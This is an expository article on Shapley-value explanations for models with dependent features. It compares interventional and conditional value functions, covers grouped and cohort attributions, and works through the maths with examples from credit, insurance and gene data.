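# Grouped, cohort and hierarchical Shapley attributions for dependent features

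## Shapley values and the problem of dependent features

Shapley values divide the result of a joint effort among those who contributed to it. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in cooperative game theory in 1953. Machine-learning researchers use them to explain individual predictions. A model takes in a set of features, such as a loan applicant's age and income, and returns a number. The Shapley values divide the difference between that number and the model's average prediction among the features. The best-known implementation is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017.

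Measuring how much a feature adds means comparing the prediction with and without it, but most models cannot run with an input missing, so another value has to replace it. If the features are independent, a random draw from the data works. If they are correlated, as they are in most real data sets, one can either draw the value without regard to the features already known or draw one that fits them. The two methods can attribute the same prediction to different features, and researchers have argued since about 2019 over which is right.

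### The formula and its axioms

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, introduce Shapley values with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B hold 49 seats each, party C holds 2, and a vote needs a simple majority. Suppose the parties join a coalition one at a time, in random order. The first party cannot pass anything alone, the second always creates a majority, and the third adds nothing. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so all three, including party C, have a Shapley value of 1/3.

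For a model with $d$ features, let $N$ be the set of all of them and let $v(S)$ stand for the prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The rule that supplies these numbers is the value function. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket holds what $j$ adds when it arrives after the members of $S$. The fraction is the share of all $d!$ orders in which exactly those features come before $j$: there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the ones before it and $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange the ones after. So $\phi_j$ is the average of what $j$ adds, over every order of arrival. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, write the sum out for three players, where it has only four terms:

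$$\phi_1=\tfrac13[v(1)-v(\emptyset)]+\tfrac16[v(12)-v(2)]+\tfrac16[v(13)-v(3)]+\tfrac13[v(123)-v(23)].$$

(Here $v(12)$ means $v(\{1,2\})$, and so on.) The number of sets doubles with each added feature, and Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for exact computation at about ten features. Beyond that, software samples the sets or orders.

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

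- Efficiency: the credits add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, so nothing remains undistributed.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them get the same credit.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs.

All four are conditions on $v$, and none involves the model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that the formula is therefore unique only for a given value function, and that the many ways to get from a model to a value function lead to very different credits. The uniqueness theorem doesn't help in choosing among them.

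### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the feature values of the target case (the person or data point whose prediction needs explaining) and $X$ for a case drawn at random from the data. A subscript $S$ picks out the features in $S$, and $\bar S$ the rest. The interventional value function is

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

To estimate it, one keeps the target case's values on $S$, copies the remaining values from some other case, runs the model on the hybrid, and averages over many such copies. Many papers call this version marginal. The conditional value function, which also goes by the names observational and on-manifold, is

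$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],$$

the average prediction among cases that share the target case's values on $S$. Here a known feature carries information about the absent ones. If waist size is known and weight is absent, the weights that enter the average are those of people with that waist size. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, describe the contrast as one between changing values and changing knowledge.

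When no features are known, both value functions give the model's average prediction, and when all features are known, both give $f(x)$. They therefore divide the same total and differ only in how they divide it. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two value functions agree in general only when the features are independent. They write that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

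### A three-feature example

A small example shows how much the results can differ. Let the model be $f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=x_2x_3$. In the data, $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, as if the same measurement had been recorded twice, but of these two the model uses only $x_2$. Feature $x_3$ is independent of both, and all three features have mean zero. The prediction for the target case $(2,2,3)$ is 6, and the average prediction is $\mathbb{E}[X_2]\,\mathbb{E}[X_3]=0$, so there are 6 units of credit to divide among the features.

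| Known features | Interventional $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 0 | 6 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 6 | 6 |
| all three | 6 | 6 |

When $x_3$ is unknown, its average of zero makes the product average to zero. When only $x_3$ is known, the product still averages to zero because $x_2$ does. When $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both known, the product is 6. The columns differ only in the row where $x_1=2$ and $x_3=3$ are known but $x_2$ is not. The interventional version still draws $x_2$ from its whole distribution and gets $3\times0=0$. Under the conditional version, $x_1=2$ implies $x_2=2$, so the result is 6.

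Putting the interventional column into the formula, with the terms in the same order as above:

$$\phi_1=0,$$
$$\phi_2=\tfrac13(0)+\tfrac16(0)+\tfrac16(6-0)+\tfrac13(6-0)=3,$$
$$\phi_3=\tfrac13(0)+\tfrac16(0)+\tfrac16(6-0)+\tfrac13(6-0)=3.$$

The conditional column gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac13(0)+\tfrac16(0)+\tfrac16(6-0)+\tfrac13(6-6)=1,$$
$$\phi_2=\tfrac13(0)+\tfrac16(0)+\tfrac16(6-0)+\tfrac13(6-6)=1,$$
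$$\phi_3=\tfrac13(0)+\tfrac16(6-0)+\tfrac16(6-0)+\tfrac13(6-0)=4.$$

The credits are therefore $(0,3,3)$ under the interventional rule and $(1,1,4)$ under the conditional one. Under the conditional rule, $x_1$ and $x_2$ share credit because either can replace the other. The credit for $x_3$ rises from 3 to 4 because of the orders in which the features can arrive. In each order, all 6 units go to the feature that completes a pair made of $x_3$ and one of the twins. Feature $x_3$ completes the pair in the four of six orders where at least one twin precedes it, and each twin completes it in one of the other two.

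### The case for each value function

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue on causal grounds that it is a mistake to give one unit of credit to $x_1$, which the model never uses. However the features are related in the world, the model's inputs cause its output, so explaining the output means saying what would happen if someone set an input to a given value. Setting an input this way leaves the joint distribution of the other inputs unchanged, and the expected output is then exactly the interventional value function. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional version and used the interventional one as an approximation, assuming independent features. Janzing and colleagues hold that the interventional version is the right quantity, and that efforts to "improve" the approximation are a step backwards.

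Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two binary features that are always equal, each value having probability 1/2, and a model that returns the first, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. The conditional Shapley value of the unused $x_2$ is $x_1/2-1/4$, which is either 1/4 or −1/4. This is consistent with the dummy axiom for $v$, because adding $x_2$ to the empty set moves the conditional expectation from 1/2 to $x_2$. Sundararajan and Najmi restate the axiom for the model itself, requiring zero credit for any feature that can never change the value of $f$. Conditional Shapley values violate this version of the axiom. They also violated it when Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of diabetes progression to data on 442 patients. The fitted model used three of the ten features, but the conditional method also gave credit to the other seven. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that someone checking a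 model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it is sensitive to a variable it ignores.

The interventional method avoids this but runs the model on inputs that cannot occur. In the three-feature example, the value for $x_1$ and $x_3$ comes from hybrids such as $(2,-1,3)$, although no case in the data has $x_1\neq x_2$. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, list hybrids that can arise from real data, such as patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic, people who finished high school before they were born, and people who live in both Idaho and Los Angeles County. The training data contain nothing like these, so the credits depend partly on the model's extrapolations.

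The extrapolation is harmless for $f=x_2x_3$, but it can produce very different interventional credits for two models that agree in every case that can arise. For example, $h=x_2x_3+10(x_1-x_2)$ equals $f$ in all such cases because the added term is then zero. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the interventional credit in a linear model as the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. The added term therefore contributes $10\times2=20$ to $x_1$ and $-20$ to $x_2$, and by linearity the interventional credits for $h$ are $(20,-17,3)$. The conditional credits are still $(1,1,4)$.

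Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make this argument in general terms and then show that it can be exploited. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The original and altered networks made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data. The altered network's interventional credit for sex was zero, while the conditional credits for the two networks were similar.

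Frye and colleagues also ran a test on synthetic data, where the right answer was known. The data had 20 features, and a handful of outliers broke the common pattern in their first five. A detector found the outliers with perfect accuracy, and an explanation counted as wrong if those five features did not receive the five largest credits. Interventional explanations were wrong a quarter of the time with the least noise in the data and two-thirds of the time with the most, while conditional explanations were wrong far less often. This is good evidence that impossible inputs make explanations worse in practice. However, the test somewhat favors the conditional method, since the experimenters knew the distribution that had generated the data and could sample from it directly.

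Outside a simulation, hardly anyone knows that distribution. Aas and colleagues favour the conditional version and warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, but they concede that the distribution "seldom is known". An exact computation needs $2^d$ different distributions, over a billion for 30 features, according to Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. In practice, one fits a second model to the data to explain the first. The tools for this have improved. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) used TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets, which can estimate each conditional expectation without retraining. It was the most accurate method in most of their comparisons and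 only slightly behind in the rest. On simulated Gaussian data, however, the most accurate methods were ones that assume Gaussian or nearly Gaussian data, and these got notably worse when Olsen and Christensen switched to another distribution, so the credits still depend on how well the second model's assumptions fit the data.

Kumar and colleagues also point out that conditional credits depend on which features one chooses to list, a difficulty that better estimation would not fix. Removing the unused $x_1$ from the example changes the conditional credits of $x_2$ and $x_3$ to 3 each, though the model and its predictions stay the same. Previously, $x_2$ had a credit of 1, and it and its twin had 2 between them. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and interventional values a catch-22, because the conditional route requires further modelling of how the features relate and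 the interventional route relies on the model's behaviour on inputs it was never fitted to.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to, so the explanation should be "true to the model", which calls for interventional values. A biologist looking for genes that govern the response to a drug cares little about any one fitted model and wants every informative gene to receive credit, so the explanation should be "true to the data", which calls for conditional values. To test the first claim, they used data from the lending site LendingClub and set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because their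 model was linear on the scale they measured and the interventional credit is exactly the change that such a replacement makes. The gene test is more informative. They simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, using real expression data from leukaemia patients, and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep a few features from a correlated set and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, but part of its advantage came from compensating for the genes that the lasso dropped. With an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated features, the interventional credits were also spread across them.

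Six years later, researchers still disagree about whether to use the conditional or the interventional version. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, prefers the conditional version for his purpose but writes that the choice "is not a settled matter", since the two target different quantities. He notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP algorithm for tree-based models, use the interventional version by default. Researchers also disagree about which version is the norm. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes the interventional value function as the most common, while Olsen and Christensen call the conditional one standard. Users do not necessarily mind impossible inputs. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a study of Shapley variants in high-stakes settings, the version that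 analysts rated clearest draws every absent feature separately. This breaks even the correlations among the absent features, which makes unrealistic combinations even more likely.

Two families of methods treat dependent features differently, but both still need a rule for absent features. The first gives credit to whole groups of dependent features, as Aas and colleagues suggested in 2019. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) do this with the conditional value function in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, where they count a cancer patient's genomic measurements as a single feature. The second is cohort Shapley, a conditional method that Mase, Owen and Seiler proposed. It averages the predictions for observed cases that are similar to the target case on the known features, so it never builds a hybrid input.

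## Treating a group of features as one player

When several correlated features carry the same information, Shapley values tend to divide the credit among them, so each feature may receive very little even if the group matters a lot. Suppose a model adds two independent quantities, which contribute 6 and 2 units to the prediction for a target case, and the data set contains six copies of the first. Conditional Shapley values give each copy 1 unit, so all six rank below the second quantity. Interventional values do the same if the model spreads its weight evenly over the copies.

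In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) found such a reversal in data on credit card clients. They trained a model to predict default from 20 features, six of which record bill amounts. Each bill amount ranked below the client's credit limit on its own, but the six ranked above it as a group. A group of six has an advantage over a single feature, so the group ranking isn't necessarily the right one. But a ranking of single features depends in part on how many columns in the data set cover each subject.

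### The quotient game and groupShapley

One way to stop credit from spreading so thinly is to make the groups the players. Take a partition $\mathcal P$ of the features into $G$ groups $B_1,\dots,B_G$, so that each feature belongs to exactly one. In the quotient game, a group is either entirely known or entirely absent. The value of a set $T$ of groups is the value of all the features in them:

$$v_{\mathcal P}(T)=v\Bigl(\bigcup_{B\in T}B\Bigr).$$

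The Shapley value of a group in this game is its joint group value. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, give the formula as

$$\phi_{B_i}=\sum_{T\subseteq\mathcal P\setminus\{B_i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(G-|T|-1)!}{G!}\,\bigl[v_{\mathcal P}(T\cup\{B_i\})-v_{\mathcal P}(T)\bigr],$$

where $|T|$ counts groups, not features. This is the ordinary Shapley formula with groups in place of features, so the four axioms carry over. Jullum and colleagues use the conditional value function, but the formula works with either.

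Grouping reduces the number of sets to evaluate from $2^d$ to $2^G$. In Jullum and colleagues' example, with 50 features in 5 groups, the number falls from about $10^{15}$ to 32. *Interpreting Parton Distributions with Shapley Values* (2026), a particle physics paper, gives 50 or more features as typical in machine learning. However, grouping reduces only the number of conditional expectations, and each one is as hard to estimate as before. With five groups of ten, for example, one still has to work out how 40 features behave given the other 10.

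*shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) describes an R package of that name and its Python counterpart, shaprpy, which can compute Shapley values for groups of features. The user passes a named list of groups to the `group` argument of the main function, `explain()`. With five or fewer groups, the package evaluates all $2^G$ sets of groups by default. With more, it samples sets in rounds until the estimates converge. Most of its methods estimate the conditional value function, but an "independence" option gives the interventional one.

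### Joint and summed group values

One can instead compute each feature's ordinary Shapley value and add up those of a group's members, as Aas and colleagues did in 2019. This summed group value generally differs from the joint value, and it saves no computation because it requires the individual features' values first.

The three-feature example shows the difference. The model is $f=x_2x_3$, $x_1$ is a copy of $x_2$, and there are 6 units of credit to divide. Put $x_1$ and $x_2$ in one group and leave $x_3$ on its own. The quotient game then involves only four sets, and the joint value of the pair is

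$$\phi_{\{1,2\}}=\tfrac12[v(12)-v(\emptyset)]+\tfrac12[v(123)-v(3)]=\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12(6)=3.$$

The other 3 units go to $x_3$. Both value functions give this result, because they differ only when $x_1$ and $x_3$ are known without $x_2$, and that set splits the group. The sums do use it:

| Method | Credit for $\{x_1,x_2\}$ | Credit for $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Summed, interventional | 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 |
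| Summed, conditional | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 |
| Joint, either value function | 3 | 3 |

$x_3$ arrives between the twins in two of the six possible orders. Under the conditional rule, it receives all 6 units in both. In the other four orders the twins arrive consecutively, and $x_3$ receives the 6 units only in the two where it comes last. Its average is 3 over those four orders, which equals the joint value, and 4 over all six. Under the interventional rule, $x_3$ receives the 6 units in only one of the two orders that separate the twins, the one that starts with $x_2$, and its average over all six stays at 3.

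For any value function on three features, the summed value of $\{1,2\}$ falls short of the joint value by one-sixth of

$$[v(13)-v(1)]+[v(23)-v(2)]-[v(3)-v(\emptyset)]-[v(123)-v(12)].$$

The first two brackets are what $x_3$ adds when half of the group is known, and the last two are what it adds when none or all of the group is known. The expression equals $6+6-0-6=6$ with the conditional values, which gives a shortfall of 1, and $0+6-0-6=0$ with the interventional values.

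Miroshnikov and colleagues work out the same model for the case where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are dependent but not identical. The conditional sum for the pair is then

$$\tfrac12x_2x_3-\tfrac16\,\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid X_1=x_1]\,x_3,$$

so the shortfall depends on what $x_1$ alone reveals about $x_2$.

The two kinds of group value can also differ when all features are independent. An example is $f=x_1x_2x_3$ with independent, mean-zero features and the same two groups. The prediction differs from its average only once all three features are known, so each feature gets a third of the credit. The pair's summed value is therefore two-thirds of the total, but its joint value is half, because the pair is one of two players in the quotient game.

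### Which group value to use

Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sums of single-feature Shapley values within each group. They argue that Shapley values are unique and that these sums are not, in general, the Shapley values of the groups. They assume that groups are the right players. The sums come from a different game, in which the features are the players and the single-feature Shapley values are also unique.

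A better argument for joint values is that they don't depend on how one records the information inside a group. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, illustrate this with a model of loan default,

$$f=\sigma(-10+x_1+2x_2+x_3),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here $x_1$ counts payments that are less than three months overdue and $x_2$ those that are more than three months overdue. The value function replaces every absent feature with zero. For an applicant with $x_1=0$, $x_2=40$ and $x_3=20$, either $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone raises the output from almost 0 to almost 1, and $x_1$ adds nothing. The two payment features therefore have a summed value of about 1/2.

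Now suppose the lender records the total number of overdue payments in place of $x_1$ and adjusts the formula so that every prediction stays the same. The total is 40, which alone brings the output close to 1. All three features now share the credit equally, and the summed value of the payment features rises to about 2/3. Their joint value is about 1/2 in both cases, because the group as a whole contains the same information.

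Chen, Chen and Ye also show that a summed value can move in the wrong direction. In a similar model, doubling one measure of an applicant's missed payments lowers the summed value of the missed-payment group from about 4/3 to about 7/6, although more missed payments can only raise the predicted risk. The joint value stays at about 1. Both examples use extreme inputs and a fixed baseline of zero, so they show that the problem can occur but don't establish how often it does.

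The same issue arises routinely with categorical features, such as a person's type of job, which most software converts into several columns of zeros and ones. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, prove that the joint value of these columns equals the conditional Shapley value of the original feature, while the sum of their separate values generally does not. They tested this on a linear model with three continuous features and one categorical feature with three levels. The sum often had the opposite sign to the correct value, and the conversion also changed the credits of the continuous features. The errors were large in almost all of the 1,000 cases. At the time, summing was the only way to handle categorical features in TreeSHAP.

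Some researchers still build group scores from single-feature values. *GRASP* (2026), a method for selecting groups of features, takes each feature's average absolute SHAP value and averages these over the group. This does not recombine credit that was split among the features. In the example with six copies, the group would score 1 and still rank below the quantity that contributes 2.

### When the sum equals the joint value

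Jullum and colleagues prove that the summed and joint values coincide under two conditions:

- The model is additive across the groups, meaning that $f(x)=\sum_i f_i(x_{B_i})$, where each $f_i$ uses only the features in group $B_i$.
- The groups are independent of one another. Features within a group may depend on each other in any way.

Both values are then equal to $f_i(x_{B_i})-\mathbb{E}[f_i(X_{B_i})]$, the amount by which the group's own part of the model departs from its average.

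The proof starts by splitting the conditional value function into one piece per group:

$$v(S)=\sum_i\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_i(X_{B_i})\mid X_{S\cap B_i}=x_{S\cap B_i}\bigr].$$

Additivity allows the split, and because of independence, features outside $B_i$ give no information about the $i$-th piece, $f_i$. What a feature adds therefore depends only on which members of its own group came before it. A random order of all the features also puts the members of each group in random order, so each feature in $B_i$ has the same Shapley value as if $f_i$ were the whole model. By efficiency, the values within the group add up to $f_i(x_{B_i})-\mathbb{E}[f_i(X_{B_i})]$. In the quotient game, $B_i$ adds exactly this amount whichever groups come before it, so its joint value equals the sum of its features' values.

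With the interventional value function, additivity is enough, because that function splits in the same way even when the groups depend on each other.

In the three-feature example, the groups are independent but the model is a product, and the conditional sums differ from the joint values. The interventional sums still match the joint values, which is possible because the two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Jullum and colleagues say that real applications rarely meet both conditions.

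### How far apart they are in simulations

Jullum and colleagues ran three experiments to see what happens when the conditions fail. They simulated ten features from a Gaussian distribution and calculated both kinds of group value for 100 test cases, once with three groups (of four, four and two features) and once with five pairs. They then measured the average absolute gap between the two values, after scaling every model's predictions to a standard deviation of 1. They used the conditional value function throughout and sampled from the true distribution, so errors in modelling the data did not affect the results.

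The first experiment used a linear model without interactions, one with products of features from the same group, and one with products of features from different groups. The correlation between all features ranged from 0 to 0.9. Stronger correlation widened the gap, but products across groups alone did not. The gap was larger with three groups than with five pairs, perhaps because sums over more features vary more.

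In the second experiment, a sum of cosines replaced the linear part, and the interactions took the form $ab+ab^2+a^2b$. Without interactions across groups, the results resembled those of the linear models. With them, the gap between summed and joint values was large even at zero correlation and did not grow as correlation increased. The gap at zero correlation is hard to reconcile with the theory. When features are independent, an interaction between two features from different groups is a game between two players, whether the players are the features or their groups. Summed and joint values should then be equal, as they were for the linear models. The reported gap probably comes from estimating each expectation as an average of 1,000 random draws, which is noisy when the model contains cubic terms.

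The third experiment held the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied the correlation between groups from 0 to 0.9, using the linear and cosine models with interactions only inside groups. The gap was small when the correlation between groups was small, despite the strong dependence within groups. With three groups, any increase in that correlation widened the gap, while with five pairs the gap widened only when the correlation was strong.

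In these models, dependence between groups made the summed and joint values differ, so putting strongly dependent features in the same group should bring them closer. The experiments don't show which value is the better explanation, because they measure only the distance between the two.

### The car insurance example and what a group value hides

Jullum and colleagues also applied groupShapley to 10,302 car insurance records. They trained a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, to predict from 23 features whether a customer had made a claim. The average predicted probability of a claim was 0.273. They sorted the features into three groups: personal information, track record and car information. Grouping reduced the number of sets to evaluate from more than 8 million to 8.

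They explained the predictions for four customers:

- For a single mother of four with an SUV, personal information raised the predicted probability most. Two of her children drive, and she travels 27 miles to work.
- For a 37-year-old father with ten penalty points and a recently revoked licence, track record raised it significantly.
- For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, personal information lowered it. His track record raised it and, to a lesser extent, so did his car.
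- For a 50-year-old woman with a minivan and no previous claims, all three groups lowered it.

These explanations are easy to read and sound plausible, but they can't be checked beyond that because nobody knows the correct credits for a real model.

The example also shows that a group value leaves out how much each feature contributed. Jullum and colleagues attribute the first customer's result partly to her 27-mile commute. The fourth customer travels 42 miles, yet her personal information lowered the prediction. Her commute may have raised it but been outweighed by other facts about her, or the model may hardly use commuting distance. The group value is the same in either case. The group also includes gender, and an auditor could not tell from the group value whether the model relies on it.

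Large credits can also cancel inside a group. In the model $h=x_2x_3+10(x_1-x_2)$ from the previous section, $x_1$ and $x_2$ get interventional credits of 20 and −17, while their joint value is 3. The joint value explains the prediction better, because the large credits come from a term that is zero in every case that can occur. However, grouping also removes evidence of which inputs the model uses.

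Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that grouping can hide single features of interest, but they consider the benefits far greater when there are many features. Whether that holds depends on who needs the explanation. Miroshnikov and colleagues note that US lenders who turn down an application must explain which attributes contributed to the decision, and a group label such as "personal information" would tell the applicant very little. They also point out that joint values do not help compute single-feature values, and that changing the groups means computing the joint values again. With summed values, regrouping takes only addition once the single-feature values exist.

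## When the two value functions give a group the same credit

In the three-feature example, the pair $\{x_1,x_2\}$ has a group value of 3 under both value functions, although the credits of its two members differ. Aas and colleagues observed in 2019 that grouping dependent features brings the interventional and conditional versions closer together. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) show when the two versions agree exactly. Their paper, *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models*, is a later version of the one with the credit card example.

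### Independent groups

Groups are mutually independent when the feature values in any set of groups give no information about the feature values in the rest. By the theorem, the interventional and conditional quotient games are then identical for every model, and so are the joint group values.

The proof is short. Let $S$ be the union of any set of whole groups. The absent features $\bar S$ then also make up whole groups, so $X_{\bar S}$ is independent of $X_S$, and

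$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]=v_{\text{int}}(S).$$

The first equality substitutes the values of the known features. The second drops the condition $X_S=x_S$ because it carries no information about $X_{\bar S}$. Neither step depends on the form of $f$, so the model may multiply features from different groups. Jullum and colleagues, by contrast, had to assume additivity across groups to show that summed and joint values coincide.

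Dependence inside a group affects the calculation only when some members of the group are known and others are absent, which never happens in the quotient game. When the groups are independent, grouping also avoids impossible inputs, because any combination of whole groups can occur in the data. For example, if a patient's two blood pressure readings form one group, every hybrid takes both readings from the same patient, so the systolic reading never falls below the diastolic one.

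When the groups are independent, computing the easier interventional version therefore also gives the conditional one. Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) prove in *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* that the mean squared error of the usual interventional estimate is at most a constant divided by the number of background cases it averages over. Using four times as many cases therefore halves the bound on the root mean squared error. Miroshnikov and colleagues knew of no such error bounds for the usual estimators of conditional values.

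The theorem covers joint group values only. Summed values can still differ, as they do in the three-feature example, although its groups are independent.

Checking groups in pairs does not establish mutual independence. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent coin flips, each worth 1 or −1, and let $z_3=z_1z_2$. Any two of the three are independent, but any two also determine the third. Suppose each variable forms its own group and the model returns $z_3$. For a case with $z_3=1$, the interventional credits are $(0,0,1)$, but the conditional credits are $(\tfrac16,\tfrac16,\tfrac23)$ because $z_1$ and $z_2$ together determine $z_3$. This matters in practice because software often forms groups from a measure of dependence between pairs of features, as Miroshnikov and colleagues do.

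Nor can one relax independence and still have agreement for every model. Take two dependent groups and a model $g$ that uses only the second. The interventional credit of the first group is zero, while its conditional credit is

$$\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(X_{B_2})\mid X_{B_1}=x_{B_1}]-\mathbb{E}[g(X_{B_2})]\bigr).$$

Since the groups are dependent, this is nonzero for some choice of $g$. The disagreement over whether an unused feature deserves credit then applies to unused groups too.

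### Groups that remain dependent

A linear model shows how large the disagreement can be. Let each of two groups have a single score, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and let

$$f=b_1z_1+b_2z_2.$$

Both scores follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is $r$. Under the interventional rule, an absent score averages to zero, so the first group's credit is simply $b_1z_1$. Under the conditional rule, the expected value of $z_2$ given $z_1$ is $rz_1$, and vice versa, which gives

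$$v(1)=b_1z_1+b_2rz_1,\qquad v(2)=b_2z_2+b_1rz_2.$$

The first group's conditional credit is then

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12v(1)+\tfrac12[v(12)-v(2)]=b_1z_1+\tfrac12r(b_2z_1-b_1z_2).$$

The last term is the difference between the two versions. The first group gains half of the part of the second group's contribution that $z_1$ predicts, and loses half of the part of its own contribution that $z_2$ predicts. The second group's credit changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, because the total is fixed.

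Let $b_1=1$, $b_2=3$, $z_1=2$ and $z_2=1$, so that the prediction is 5. The interventional credits are 2 and 3. With a correlation of 0.4, the gap is

$$\tfrac12\times0.4\times(3\times2-1\times1)=1,$$

and the conditional credits are 3 and 2. A moderate correlation has reversed the ranking of the groups. At $r=0.2$ the conditional credits are equal, and at $r=0.1$ they are 2.25 and 2.75, still in the interventional order.

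The gap is usually smaller than in this case. For the same model with $r=0.4$, the root-mean-square gap is about 0.55, or 16% of the standard deviation of the predictions. So the choice of value function usually makes little difference for a linear model whose group scores are weakly correlated, but it can change which of two closely matched groups ranks first.

### Similar models with different credits

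The theorem also bears on a problem that remains after choosing the interventional version. When features are dependent, many models can fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. The interventional values of these models can differ widely, as they did for $x_2x_3$ and $x_2x_3+10(x_1-x_2)$.

Miroshnikov and colleagues give the example

$$f_\alpha=(1+\alpha)x_1+(1-\alpha)x_2+x_3,$$

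where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are almost equal and all features have mean zero. Changing $\alpha$ hardly changes the predictions, because it only adds a multiple of $x_1-x_2$. But the interventional credits of the first two features are $(1+\alpha)x_1$ and $(1-\alpha)x_2$. For a case where both features are about 1, the model with $\alpha=0$ gives them one unit each, while the model with $\alpha=1$ gives two units to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$. Their conditional credits are about one unit each in both models, and the joint value of the pair is about 2 in both.

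Miroshnikov and colleagues worry that when a company periodically retrains its model, an applicant's prediction could stay the same while the explanation shifts from one feature to another. The two versions of $f_\alpha$ do use different inputs, but an applicant who receives two different reasons for the same decision may reasonably find them confusing.

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that two models' conditional Shapley values never differ by more than their predictions do, where both differences are root-mean-square and the difference in Shapley values is taken over all the features together. When the groups are independent, interventional joint values obey the same limit because they equal the conditional ones.

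Interventional values of single features have no such limit. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal the same standard normal variable plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and compare a model that always returns zero with $f=10(x_1-x_2)$. The root-mean-square difference between the two models' predictions is only about 0.14. The credits of the second model are $10x_1$ and $-10x_2$, each with a standard deviation of about 10, while the first model's credits are zero. Less noise and a larger multiplier can bring the predictions arbitrarily close together and move the credits arbitrarily far apart. The joint value of the pair in the second model equals the prediction, so in this example its root-mean-square distance from zero is also about 0.14.

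For dependent features in general, the stability of interventional values depends on how often a combination of feature values would occur if the known and absent features were independent, compared with how often it occurs in the data. If the frequency under independence is never more than a fixed multiple of the frequency in the data, interventional values are stable up to a constant, which rises with the strength of the dependence. The same ratio limits how far a model's interventional and conditional values can differ. Miroshnikov (2024), in a seminar talk with the same title as the paper, gives the stability result for groups, where only the ratios for sets of whole groups matter.

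Correlated normal data have no such fixed multiple, however weak the correlation. If $r=0.4$ and $z_1=10$, then $z_2$ has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 0.92. A value of $z_2$ near 0 is more than four standard deviations from that mean, yet hybrids often contain such values because the interventional rule draws $z_2$ without regard to $z_1$. The mismatch grows without limit as $z_1$ increases. A model could return enormous numbers in that region with almost no effect on its average error, but this would change the interventional values a great deal.

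This holds for group scores as well as for single features, so near-independence between groups does not guarantee that the two value functions give nearly equal credits for every model. The gap was modest in the linear example because a linear model extrapolates in a regular way. Flexible models may not, so their behavior has to be tested by experiment.

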